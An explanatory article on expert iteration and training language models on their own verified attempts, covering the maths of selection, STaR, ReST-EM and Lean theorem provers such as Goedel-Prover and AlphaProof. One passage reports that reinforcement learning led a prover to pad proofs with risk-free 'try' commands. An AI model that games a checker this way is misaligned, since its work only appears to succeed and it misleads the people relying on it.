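# Training language models on their own selected attempts: how the rollout-and-distillation loop works and what limits it

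## How a model can be trained on its own attempts

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. The draw is random, so two attempts at the same problem will usually differ, and one may be right where the other is wrong. To make use of this variation, developers let a model attempt many tasks many times, keep the attempts that succeed, and train the model on those. The improved model then makes the next batch of attempts.

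One complete attempt, including the model's reasoning and any actions it takes, is a rollout. The loop has four steps:

1. Collect tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, theorems to prove, or programs to write.
2. Generate rollouts. The current model attempts each task several times, often dozens of times.
3. Select. A verifier (a proof checker, a test suite, a comparison with the known answer) accepts or rejects each rollout. Where no exact check exists, developers rely on human raters or on a reward model, a second model that has learned from human judgements to score outputs.
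4. Train a model on the accepted rollouts.

One pass through these steps is a round, and the model that comes out of it is a new generation.

The loop often starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained on tasks or instructions. Developers have two main tools for the fourth step: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given examples token by token, and reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rollouts more or less likely according to the reward each one receives. Distillation is any training in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of another (the teacher). In this loop, the teacher is the model's previous generation, whose failed attempts the verifier has removed.

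*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one round with five answers to a question about a babysitter's pay. Three of the five are right, a success rate of 60%. The verifier, itself a language model, accepts two of the three right answers and one wrong one, so the accepted set is 66.7% right. A student that copied this set perfectly would gain 6.7 percentage points, and an imperfect student would gain less. With an exact verifier, the accepted set would have been 100% right.

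### What selection does to the model's distribution

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model produces rollout y on task x. Let r(x,y) be 1 if the verifier accepts the rollout and 0 if it does not. The model's success rate on the task is the total probability of its successful rollouts:

p(x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y), summed over all possible rollouts y.

Throwing away the failures leaves a new distribution, the selected distribution:

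π⁺(y|x) = π(y|x) r(x,y) / p(x).

Selection reduces the probability of every failure to zero and multiplies the probability of every success by 1/p(x). *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers a task with one of two correct responses, A and B, with probabilities 0.01 and 0.04, or with a wrong response with probability 0.95. The success rate p(x) is 0.05, so after selection A has probability 0.2 and B has 0.8, and B is still four times as likely as A. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, selection cannot favor an elegant solution over a clumsy one, and it cannot add a solution that the model never writes.

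Fine-tuning on the accepted rollouts moves the model towards π⁺. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes STaR, ReST and ReST-EM this way, all three of which are early versions of the loop for language models.

Reinforcement learning looks like a different procedure, but with a 0/1 reward it begins by moving the model in the same direction. Its aim is to raise p(x). The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, the gradient of the success rate is

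∇p(x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x).

REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, estimates that sum from sampled rollouts. Fine-tuning instead holds π⁺ fixed and raises the average log-probability that the model gives to samples from it. While the model is still the one that wrote the rollouts, the gradient is

Σ π⁺(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = (1/p(x)) Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇p(x) / p(x).

On a single task, the two methods differ only by the factor 1/p(x), which changes the step size. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves the same identity for the overall success rate and treats REINFORCE as a special case of imitating success.

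The factor 1/p(x) matters more when there are many tasks, because their gradients point in different directions and the factor affects how much each one counts. Suppose a developer generates the same number of rollouts for every task and keeps all the successes. A task with success rate 0.5 then supplies ten times as many examples as a task with success rate 0.05. This imbalance cancels the factor, so the combined gradient is the ordinary reinforcement learning gradient times a constant. If the developer instead keeps the same number of successes for each task, the factor remains and hard tasks count for more.

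The same choice arises in reinforcement learning. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) note that REINFORCE divides the summed contributions of the successes by the number of rollouts, while their method divides by the number of successes. If 2 of 32 rollouts succeed, each success has a weight of 1/32 under REINFORCE and 1/2 under their method. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each rollout against others on the same task, lies in between. Kim and Barke calculate that, with groups of 16 rollouts, GRPO multiplies the gradient by about 3.16 on a task with a success rate of 0.05 and by 1.87 on one with a success rate of 0.5. The harder task therefore gets about 1.7 times the weight of the easier one, compared with 10 times under 1/p(x) weighting.

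### Why one round does not bring success to 100%

The selected distribution contains only successful attempts, so a model that matched it exactly would succeed on every attempt at any task its predecessor had any chance of solving. In practice, a round of training produces a model that falls well short of this.

The developer has only a handful of samples from π⁺, and for some tasks none. The model also uses one set of parameters for all tasks, so a change that helps with one can interfere with another. Developers want the model to do well on new problems too, and because there are no selected attempts for those, it has to apply what it learned from other problems.

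The less often a model solves a task, the further it would have to move to match its selected attempts. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is exactly −log p(x) from the selected distribution to the current model, where p(x) is the model's probability of solving task x. That is about 0.7 for a task the model solves half the time, and 6.9 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

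Small errors also add up over a long rollout. In Russo's analysis, the shortfall in success rate is at most the square root of Δ/2, where Δ is the student's excess loss summed over all the tokens. An excess of 0.0001 per token comes to 1 over 10,000 tokens, and the bound then allows a shortfall of about 71 percentage points. This is a worst case, not a forecast, since many slips in wording do not make the answer wrong.

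When outcomes depend partly on chance, even perfect imitation of successful attempts can achieve very little. Russo gives the example of an agent that picks at random between two actions, one of which succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The better action appears in 50.5% of the successes, so an agent that imitates them raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, whereas always choosing the better action would give 50.5%. The gain is small because most of the successes were due to luck, which imitation cannot reproduce. This problem matters less for written proofs, whose validity depends only on the text, than for agents working on live web pages that sometimes fail to load. However, Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, as long as the verifier checks for the kind of success the developer cares about.

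### Which tasks reach the training set

A task contributes to the training set only if at least one of its rollouts succeeds. The usual measure of this is pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k rollouts succeeds. For a single task with success rate p, and k independent rollouts, the probability is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Take 32 rollouts a task, and a task collection with equal numbers of easy, hard and very hard problems:

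| Success rate per rollout | Chance of at least one success in 32 | Average number of successes in 32 | Share of all accepted rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 100% | 16 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 1.6 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.2% |

The very hard problems make up a third of the tasks but only about one in 550 accepted rollouts, so the training set consists mostly of what the model can already sometimes do. Keeping one success per task makes the split between easy and hard problems more even, but the very hard ones still supply under 2% of the examples because 97% of them have no success to keep. Finding those successes by sampling more takes a lot of compute. If the model solves a problem at a rate of 0.001, a developer needs about 693 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success.

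Reinforcement learning has the same problem. If every rollout in a group fails, GRPO has nothing to compare and makes no update. Kim and Barke calculate that with 128 rollouts per group and a success rate of 0.0001, about 98.7% of groups produce no update.

A developer can raise the model's success rate by giving it a hint or the opening of a solution, but this also changes what the model learns. In Kim and Barke's example, guidance raises the probability of one successful response, A, from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowers that of another, B, from 0.04 to 0.02. The success rate rises from 5% to 12%, and A's share of the successes rises from 20% to 83%. Whether that is good depends on whether A is the solution worth learning. Kim and Barke found a benefit when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems it rarely solved. Without guidance, training collapsed towards the few problems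 the model had already solved. Guidance exposed the model to more varied successes and delayed or prevented the collapse.

Repeated rounds can also help the model solve very hard problems, provided that skill carries over from one task to another. Suppose that training on the easy and hard problems raises the success rate on the very hard ones from 0.001 to 0.01. The chance of at least one success in 32 rollouts then rises from 3% to about 28%, and the next training set contains many problems that the last one lacked. If nothing carries over, the next round collects roughly the same problems.

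There is also an exact link between pass@k and the weight 1/p(x). Fine-tuning with that weight raises log p(x), and Tajwar and colleagues expand its gradient as a series:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the average success rate. Dividing by the number of successes among N rollouts gives, on average, the sum of the first N terms. More rollouts therefore add later terms as well as reducing noise, and these later terms matter most on tasks where success is rare.

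### Continuous reinforcement learning and the slower loop

The two gradients match only when a model learns from rollouts it generated with its current parameters. In a reinforcement learning run, the model generates a batch, takes a small training step, and generates the next batch with the updated parameters. This can continue for thousands of steps. In the slower loop, a developer freezes a model, collects many rollouts, filters them, and takes many training steps on the ones that remain before generating more.

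Russo describes both with a single algorithm whose setting is the number of training steps between refreshes. With one step, it is REINFORCE. With more, the later steps move the model towards a fixed target, the selected distribution of the frozen model that generated the data. These steps no longer follow the gradient of the current model's success rate, because the model has changed since the data was generated. Taking more steps per refresh is attractive because generating and checking new rollouts often takes far more resources than training further on existing ones.

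Stored rollouts also let the developer choose which model to train as the student. The next generation can start from the base model again, have a different size, or learn from the rollouts of several specialist models at once. A single reinforcement learning run, by contrast, improves only one set of parameters. The two procedures are easy to combine. A developer can use reinforcement learning to produce a strong model, sample from it, filter the samples and train a separate model on them. On-policy distillation is a hybrid in which the student generates the rollouts and a teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token.

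The procedures also differ in how they use failures. Most reinforcement learning algorithms compare each rollout with the average for its task and make the below-average ones less likely, while fine-tuning on successes discards failures. Discarding them loses information but makes training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* explains why: an objective built only from successes has an upper limit, whereas a model learning from stored failures can keep lowering their probability indefinitely and may break down in the process.

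Frequent refreshing can also make the model's outputs less varied. Huang and colleagues analyse a model that repeatedly trains on its own unfiltered samples. The average update is zero, but random errors lower the model's expected entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over possible outputs) at each step, provided the entropy function meets a condition on its shape. With a fixed teacher, the target stays the same, so the errors do not build up in this way.

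### Origins in game playing

The pattern comes from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced on the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Their system had a fast neural network, the apprentice, and a slow search program, the expert, which simulated thousands of continuations from a position. In each iteration, the apprentice played games against itself to produce positions, the expert found good moves for them, and a new apprentice learned to predict those moves. The new apprentice then guided the expert's search, which made the expert stronger.

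On a 9×9 board, a search guided by the network won 97% of games against the same search without it. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, at equal numbers of search iterations, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. It also learned stronger play faster than REINFORCE did. According to Anthony and colleagues, the pace of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice approaches the expert. Both factors also apply to language models, where filtering many rollouts replaces the search. Researchers now use the term "expert iteration" for any repeated fine-tuning on the successful results of a model's own search or sampling, including in theorem provers built on language models.

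DeepMind developed the same method independently for Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started AlphaGo Zero from random play, with no human games. A search of 1,600 simulations chose each move, and the network learned to predict both the search's preferences and the eventual winner. After three days and 4.9 million games it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. (In Go programming "rollout" meant a fast random game played out to judge a position, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, note that the program used none.)

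AlphaGo Zero also shows that a network trained to imitate a search can remain much weaker than the search itself. A larger version trained for 40 days reached a superhuman rating of 5,185 with search on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. Without search, its network rated 3,055.

In the same month, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the scheme as a way to build AI systems that stay aligned, meaning that they keep acting as their overseers intend. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) starts from the difficulty of writing down a reward that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly applies a procedure that improves its policy. If someone found a procedure that improved a model while preserving its alignment, the same loop could produce a system that was both powerful and aligned. Christiano did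 not think that game-style search towards a simple goal in the real world would be such a procedure, but hoped that letting a model "think longer" might be.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) explains the resulting plan using the example of a personal assistant. A model first learns to imitate a human. In the amplification step, the human works with many copies of the model, asking one to schedule the team's meetings and another to handle the client's budget, and together they make better decisions than the human could alone. In the distillation step, a new model learns to reproduce the group's decisions quickly and with fewer resources. The human then works with copies of the new model, and the process repeats. For the plan to succeed, both steps must preserve alignment, and some humans must be able to keep improving on their own abilities by delegating in this way.

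The first experiments tested only part of this. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program that split questions into easier ones stood in for the human. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. This showed that the loop can be stable without an outside reward. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it left open whether people can break up real problems in this way.

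Readers of Christiano's original post doubted the distillation step in particular. One argued that nothing makes an arbitrary step of supervised learning safe, and that a developer who used only training methods known to be safe would probably fall behind competitors who used any method. Another pointed out that a game of Go eventually has a winner, which keeps the network's judgements tied to reality, while a model consulting copies of itself has no such check. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded. Developers of language models later used verifiers to provide that grounding, which brought back the external reward Christiano had hoped to do without.

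## Theorem provers trained on proofs a computer has checked

The loop's most reliable verifier is in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step of an answer. Mathematicians write formal proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs with an exact language for statements and arguments. In Lean, the claim that 7 never divides 2ⁿ + 1 fits on one line. A proof is usually a list of tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be shown, for example by simplifying an expression or splitting a goal in two. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the resulting argument and accepts or rejects it.

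### The 2022 experiment at OpenAI

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, applied expert iteration to a language model that proved theorems in Lean. They noted that a Go program playing against itself faces harder games as it improves, because its opponent is always equally strong. A prover has no opponent, and if a statement is too hard, the set-up doesn't produce an easier one to practice on. The team therefore supplied many statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, and tested whether the model could work its way up from the easy ones.

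The model had 774 million parameters, which is small by later standards. It was trained first on web text and mathematical writing, then on human proofs from mathlib, Lean's main library. Each rollout was a whole proof search. At each step, the model proposed eight tactics for the most promising goal and Lean ran them, for up to 512 steps. To rank the goals, the model also predicted how short the remaining proof would be. Successful searches provided training data for both proposing tactics and ranking goals, including examples of dead ends, which were goals the search visited but never proved.

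Each round had three steps:

1. The latest model made one search for each of about 25,000 mathlib statements.
2. The team added the proof steps from successful searches to a collection from all earlier rounds and removed duplicates, which they found important for keeping training stable.
3. They fine-tuned the original model, not the latest one, on this collection and the human proofs together.

After eight rounds, the share of held-out mathlib theorems that the model proved in a single search had risen from 56.3% to 62.6%. Each doubling of the number of rounds added about two percentage points. On the training statements, the number proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476, while the average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. All these statements already had human proofs, but training on its own proofs still improved the model. By iteration 9, generated data made up more than 90% of the training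 set. However, the human proofs stayed in the training set throughout, and the original model had already learned from them.

A model that keeps searching will solve more problems even if it learns nothing. To measure this effect, Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that skipped the retraining and only drew more searches from the first model. They counted a problem as solved once any search so far had proved it. The loop with retraining solved more problems, but it also used more compute, since it had to search the training statements and retrain the model each time. The team therefore estimated how the second loop would have done if it had spent that extra compute on the test problems, and retraining still did clearly better. They extrapolated this estimate from the sampling curve instead of doing a separate run, but it addressed the objection that the gains came from extra compute alone,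 which many later papers on the loop leave open.

The clearest evidence came from artificial inequalities. A program combined well-known results, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, into 5,600 new statements, with 800 at each of seven depths of combination. The model started with proofs of 100 other, easy inequalities. At the greatest depth, the loop solved 6 of the 800 problems with retraining and none without it. The model had seen no human proof at that depth, so it could only have reached those problems by learning from easier ones.

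To target school competitions, the team wrote 327 problems in Lean by hand, mostly from training books for young contestants. The model solved 100 of them, which Polu and colleagues took as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. Adding the inequalities and the competition problems to the loop raised the single-search score on the validation half of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, from 31.3% to 33.6%, compared with 28.5% before any rounds. On the test half, with 64 searches per problem, the final model reached 36.6%, only three points more than before the rounds. It could rarely chain more than two or three difficult reasoning steps.

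The full run took about 2,000 days on a single A100 graphics processor (GPU). Eight rounds of 33,200 searches, at the reported average of 0.1 GPU-hours per search, would account for about 1,100 of those days, so generating rollouts took more than half of the compute.

### Goedel-Prover: a complete recipe

Three years later, *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same loop on about 70 times as many statements. Its model wrote each proof in one go, without search or feedback from Lean along the way.

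Formal statements were scarce, so the team translated ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, which is called autoformalization. They trained two translation models that differed in style and had each write eight versions of each of 928,000 problems. They kept a version only if Lean accepted it as grammatical and a general language model judged that it matched the original problem in at least two of four tries. For each problem, they then picked one surviving version from each translator. This gave 1.64 million statements, and adding an existing collection, Lean Workbook, brought the total to 1.78 million.

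For the first round, an older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, wrote 16 proofs of each statement. Lean checked them, and the team kept one correct proof, chosen at random, for each statement that had any. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base on these proofs. The new prover wrote the next batch, and the team added the correct proofs to the collection and trained again, starting from the same base model. The first round was therefore distillation from another team's model, and only the later rounds used the prover's own attempts.

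Lin and colleagues report the hardware and time for a round over the full set, which allows a rough breakdown of its cost:

| Step | Hardware | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements | 64 H100 GPUs | 6 hours | 384 GPU-hours |
| Check the proofs in Lean | 8,000 CPUs | 10 hours | 80,000 CPU-hours |
| Train for one epoch (one pass over the data) | 4 H100 GPUs | 12 hours | 48 GPU-hours |

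Generating proofs took eight times as many GPU-hours as one epoch of training, or four times as many when the team trained for two epochs. Checking the proofs took even longer than generating them, despite running on 8,000 CPUs. Each batch had about 28.5 million proofs, and checking took roughly ten CPU-seconds per proof.

After eight rounds, Goedel-Prover solved 57.6% of miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, the source of the first round's proofs, solved 50.0%. The gap was about as large at 3,200 attempts per problem, with scores of 62.7% and 54.9%. Lin and colleagues achieved these results using only supervised fine-tuning.

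They did not use all the statements from the start, and their records show what happened each time they added more. These are the counts for the translated problems, without Lean Workbook:

| Iteration | Statements available | Statements with a proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 270,000 | 128,700 | |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 25% |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 164% |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 2.5% |
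| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 100% |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 1.4% |

The largest gains came when new statements were added. From iteration 4 on, another round over the same statements raised the number solved by only 1% to 3%. Even that overstates what the model learned, because the counts are cumulative and 16 more attempts at each unsolved problem would have produced some new proofs without any retraining. Lin and colleagues ran no control like the one from 2022. On Lean Workbook, whose 140,000 statements were in the loop throughout, the number solved rose by around a thousand a round, from 20,600 to 30,300.

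### What each further round added

Two projects from 2026 also found that the first rounds brought most of the benefit. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) adapted BFS-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model for olympiad problems, to mathematical optimization, the university subject of finding the best value of a function under constraints. On a test of 400 optimization theorems, the original model solved 13.25% with a budget of one attempt and 32.00% with a budget of 32. After two rounds of expert iteration, it solved 28.75% and 50.00%.

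Most of this gain came in the first round. Li and colleagues suggest that the loop quickly solves the easy and moderately hard problems, leaving the hardest for later rounds. Those need longer proofs, where a single mistake is more likely to ruin the attempt, and the training data may not contain what they require. This explanation fits the fact that rarely solved problems supply few training examples, but the team did not test it separately.

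Their work also gives a reason to train on a model's own proofs. When the team tried to teach the prover new subjects by fine-tuning it on formalized textbooks on convex and real analysis, its scores fell. The convex analysis proofs were also less probable under the original model than the proofs from expert iteration. According to Li and colleagues, the model picked up the textbooks' style of tactic, which was valid but often unproductive, and this displaced better tactics during search. The final recipe combined the textbooks with a much larger set of the model's own proofs, so the rise from 13.25% to 28.75% reflects the effect of the mixture and not the loop alone.

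In the other project, *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026), the scores eventually went down. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite proofs that were already correct. One version of the model learned to shorten proofs, one to divide them into more self-contained parts (modularity), and one to cite fewer named theorems (dependencies). In each round, the model rewrote every proof several times, Lean checked the rewrites, and a formula scored the valid ones. The model then learned from pairs of rewrites to prefer a valid improvement to a failed attempt, and a larger improvement to a smaller one. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) had earlier trained a model to shorten proofs by fine-tuning it on its best valid attempts.

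| Project and goal | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImProver 2: fewer tactics | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| ImProver 2: more separate parts | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| ImProver 2: fewer named theorems | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | not run |
| ProofOptimizer: shorter miniF2F proofs | 17.6% | 33.4% | 45.1% | 49.0% | not run |
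| ProofOptimizer: shorter PutnamBench proofs | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 8.2% | not run |

The ImProver 2 figures are average improvements per theorem, using the best of 16 attempts, and the ProofOptimizer figures are average reductions in length from a single attempt. PutnamBench problems come from a university competition, and their proofs were about four times as long as the miniF2F proofs.

Ahuja and colleagues attribute the decline to saturation rather than unstable training. They argue that once the model has learned the most common and useful rewrites, later rounds produce few new ones, and the training examples become narrower and noisier. They had mixed old examples with new ones in every round to prevent such a decline. Another possible cause is that they trained each model from the previous one, so damage from one round could carry over to the next, whereas Polu and colleagues and Lin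 and colleagues went back to the same starting model each time. No run in *ImProver 2* separates the two explanations.

ProofOptimizer also continued from the latest model, yet it improved in all three of its rounds. One difference that helped was that the shortened proofs from each round became the inputs to the next, so the tasks changed as the model improved. On miniF2F, the gains shrank from about 16 points to 12 and then 4. On PutnamBench, where the model had removed much less of each proof, the gains stayed between 1 and 2 points a round.

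### AlphaProof and the use of problem variants

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a much larger supply of problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system turned about one million problems into 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem multiple times. A network with 3 billion parameters proposed tactics and guided a search similar to that of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero.

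Training ran continuously instead of in separate rounds. A scheduling program picked a statement and randomly assigned the system to prove or disprove it. If attempts at a statement failed, the program raised the search budget for later attempts at it, up to a limit. It gave lower priority to statements the system had repeatedly failed to solve or could reliably prove, which concentrated effort on those with mixed results. The network learned to predict the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs, and learned nothing from failed attempts. Human proofs from mathlib made up a fixed 10% of each training batch. The part that proposes tactics learned by imitating successes, as in expert iteration, although Hubert and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning.

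This training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and producing the statements to train on took about 100,000.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof ran the loop again at test time. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target theorem, including special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trained on these variants and the target itself until it found a proof or used up its budget. Like the 2022 inequalities, the variants gave the model easier problems to learn from, but they were all written for a single target.

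| Method and compute per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems | PutnamBench test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of training, because 500 TPU-days is a thousand times the largest search budget in the table. Polu and colleagues had adjusted for this kind of difference. Still, AlphaProof's results on new problems were strong for the time. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it proved three of the five non-geometry problems after training for two to three days on variants of each. These included the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, AlphaProof earned 28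 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. It also proved 99.6% of the problems in a corrected version of the miniF2F test set, while the 2022 model had proved 36.6% of those in the original.

### What a perfect checker leaves unsolved

A checker can only reward a proof that the model has written. At the end of Goedel-Prover's run, about 710,000 of the 1.64 million translated statements and 78% of Lean Workbook still had no proof, so they added nothing to the training set. Some of these statements were probably false. AlphaProof could learn from false statements by disproving them, but when it could not prove a true statement, the network had no proof to imitate.

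When a proof fails, Lean also reports where and why. Li, Tian and Wang (2026) used these error messages as training data in *Compile to Compress*. They found that three kinds of message covered about half of one prover's errors on miniF2F, which suggested that a model could learn general ways to repair proofs. They paired each failed proof with a correct proof of the same theorem, had another language model explain the error, and trained the prover to turn the failed proof into the correct one. In later rounds, the prover repaired its own failed proofs, and the successful repairs became new training examples. This method uses many attempts that a plain filter would discard, and a repair may reach a proof that fresh attempts would miss, but each example must still end in a correct proof.

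Lean also checks only whether a proof is correct, not how well it is written. When Lin and colleagues added reinforcement learning to Goedel-Prover, its score with 32 attempts rose from 57.5% to 60.5%, but its score with 3,200 attempts rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%. The average number of uses of `try` per proof rose from one and a half to five. This command runs a tactic and continues even if the tactic fails, so a model can add it throughout a proof without risk. Such additions make proofs longer and slower to check. Gu and colleagues cite another prover's solution to a 2025 olympiad problem, which was 4,357 lines long, 16 times the length of the version in ordinary language. They also found that a model trained on shortened proofs scored about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals, so untidy proofs may also worsen the next model trained on them.

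The hardest problem to fix is that a formal statement may not mean what its author intended. A translation can drop a condition, which may make the theorem false. It can also include contradictory assumptions, which make the theorem trivial because anything follows from a contradiction, and Lean will accept the proof. Hubert and colleagues found errors of both kinds in miniF2F, which people had translated by hand. Lin and colleagues first counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, then withdrew one after learning that its statement was wrong.

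Machine translation makes such errors more common. Experts who checked AlphaProof's translations of 50 olympiad problems judged 60% correct overall, but only a third of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Goedel-Prover used a language model to judge whether translated statements were faithful, and that model can misjudge them even though the proof checker is exact.

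A wrong translation does limited harm in training. Hubert and colleagues point out that it is still a definite problem that the system can prove or disprove, and that a proof of it is still valid reasoning. The error matters when someone wants the answer to the original question. For the 2024 olympiad, experts therefore wrote the formal statements by hand, and their first attempts at one of the combinatorics problems failed for more than a day.

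## STaR and ReST-EM: keeping solutions whose final answer is right

Few mathematics problems come with a formal statement that a computer can check, but many have a known final answer, and many programming problems have tests. These checks are easy to run and cover far more tasks than Lean does, but they don't test how the model got its result. For example, an answer check would accept a solution that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, because the result, 1/4, is correct.

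### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", wanted a model to learn to write out its reasoning before answering. Collecting human-written reasoning was expensive, so they designed a method that needs only about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with answers. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

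1. The current model reads the worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each training question, once per question.
2. The team keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the team shows it the right answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. This is rationalization. If the new attempt ends in the right answer, the team keeps it and deletes the hint, so the example looks as if the model had solved the question unaided.
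4. The team fine-tunes the original GPT-J, not the latest model, on both sets of examples.

The rounds continue until the scores stop rising. Without the third step, rationalization, the model stops improving once it stops solving new questions. Rationalization adds unsolved questions to the training set, because the model can explain an answer it is given more easily than it can find one.

The effect was clearest on addition. Even with worked examples, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalization raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. Without rationalization, the model did poorly on sums of each length until it had mastered the next shorter length.

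The other two tests were CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight calculations.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J prompted with examples, answer only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-J prompted with examples, reasoning first | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
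| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3, 30 times larger, fine-tuned to answer directly | 73.0% | not reported |

The STaR scores come from the best round, so they are slightly too high. On GSM8K, rationalization produced usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the training questions. After more than 40 rounds, about 71% of the questions still had no accepted solution.

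Checking only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Suppose that GPT-J, with its starting accuracy of 36.6%, either knew an answer or picked one of the five options at random. It would then have known about 21% of the answers and guessed another 16% correctly, so more than two in five of the solutions accepted in the first round would have been lucky guesses. If it knew the same 21% but each question had only two options, the share would be about two in three. Zelikman and colleagues described this as an open problem for questions that are easy to guess.

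The STaR paper also tested sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, as an alternative to rationalization. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On addition, the written working became nonsense and the model stopped improving. The standard method does seem to have improved the reasoning. In a small study, 20 crowdworkers compared explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher.

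### ReST-EM: many samples and a cap

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped rationalization because in early trials it led to many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. They instead drew many samples per problem at a temperature of 0.7. Zelikman and colleagues had found that temperature harmful, but with a much weaker model. Neither team tested why their results differed.

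The name ReST-EM combines ReST, an earlier method from Gulcehre and colleagues, with expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps: here, generating and filtering solutions, then fine-tuning on them. The reason this should help follows from an inequality. For any distribution q over the accepted rollouts y of a task x,

log p(x) ≥ Σ q(y) log [π(y|x) / q(y)],

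where p(x) is the model's success rate and π(y|x) is the probability that it writes y. The two sides are equal when q is the selected distribution π⁺, which is what the first step samples from. Fine-tuning then raises the right-hand side, so log p(x) must rise by at least as much. This guarantee covers only the average over the training tasks, and it assumes that the developer has the whole of π⁺ and not just a few dozen samples.

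Singh and colleagues used three of Google's PaLM 2 models, PaLM 2-S, PaLM 2-S* and the larger PaLM 2-L, without giving their parameter counts. The tasks were 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the current model wrote 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem. The team kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem and used them to fine-tune the original base model.

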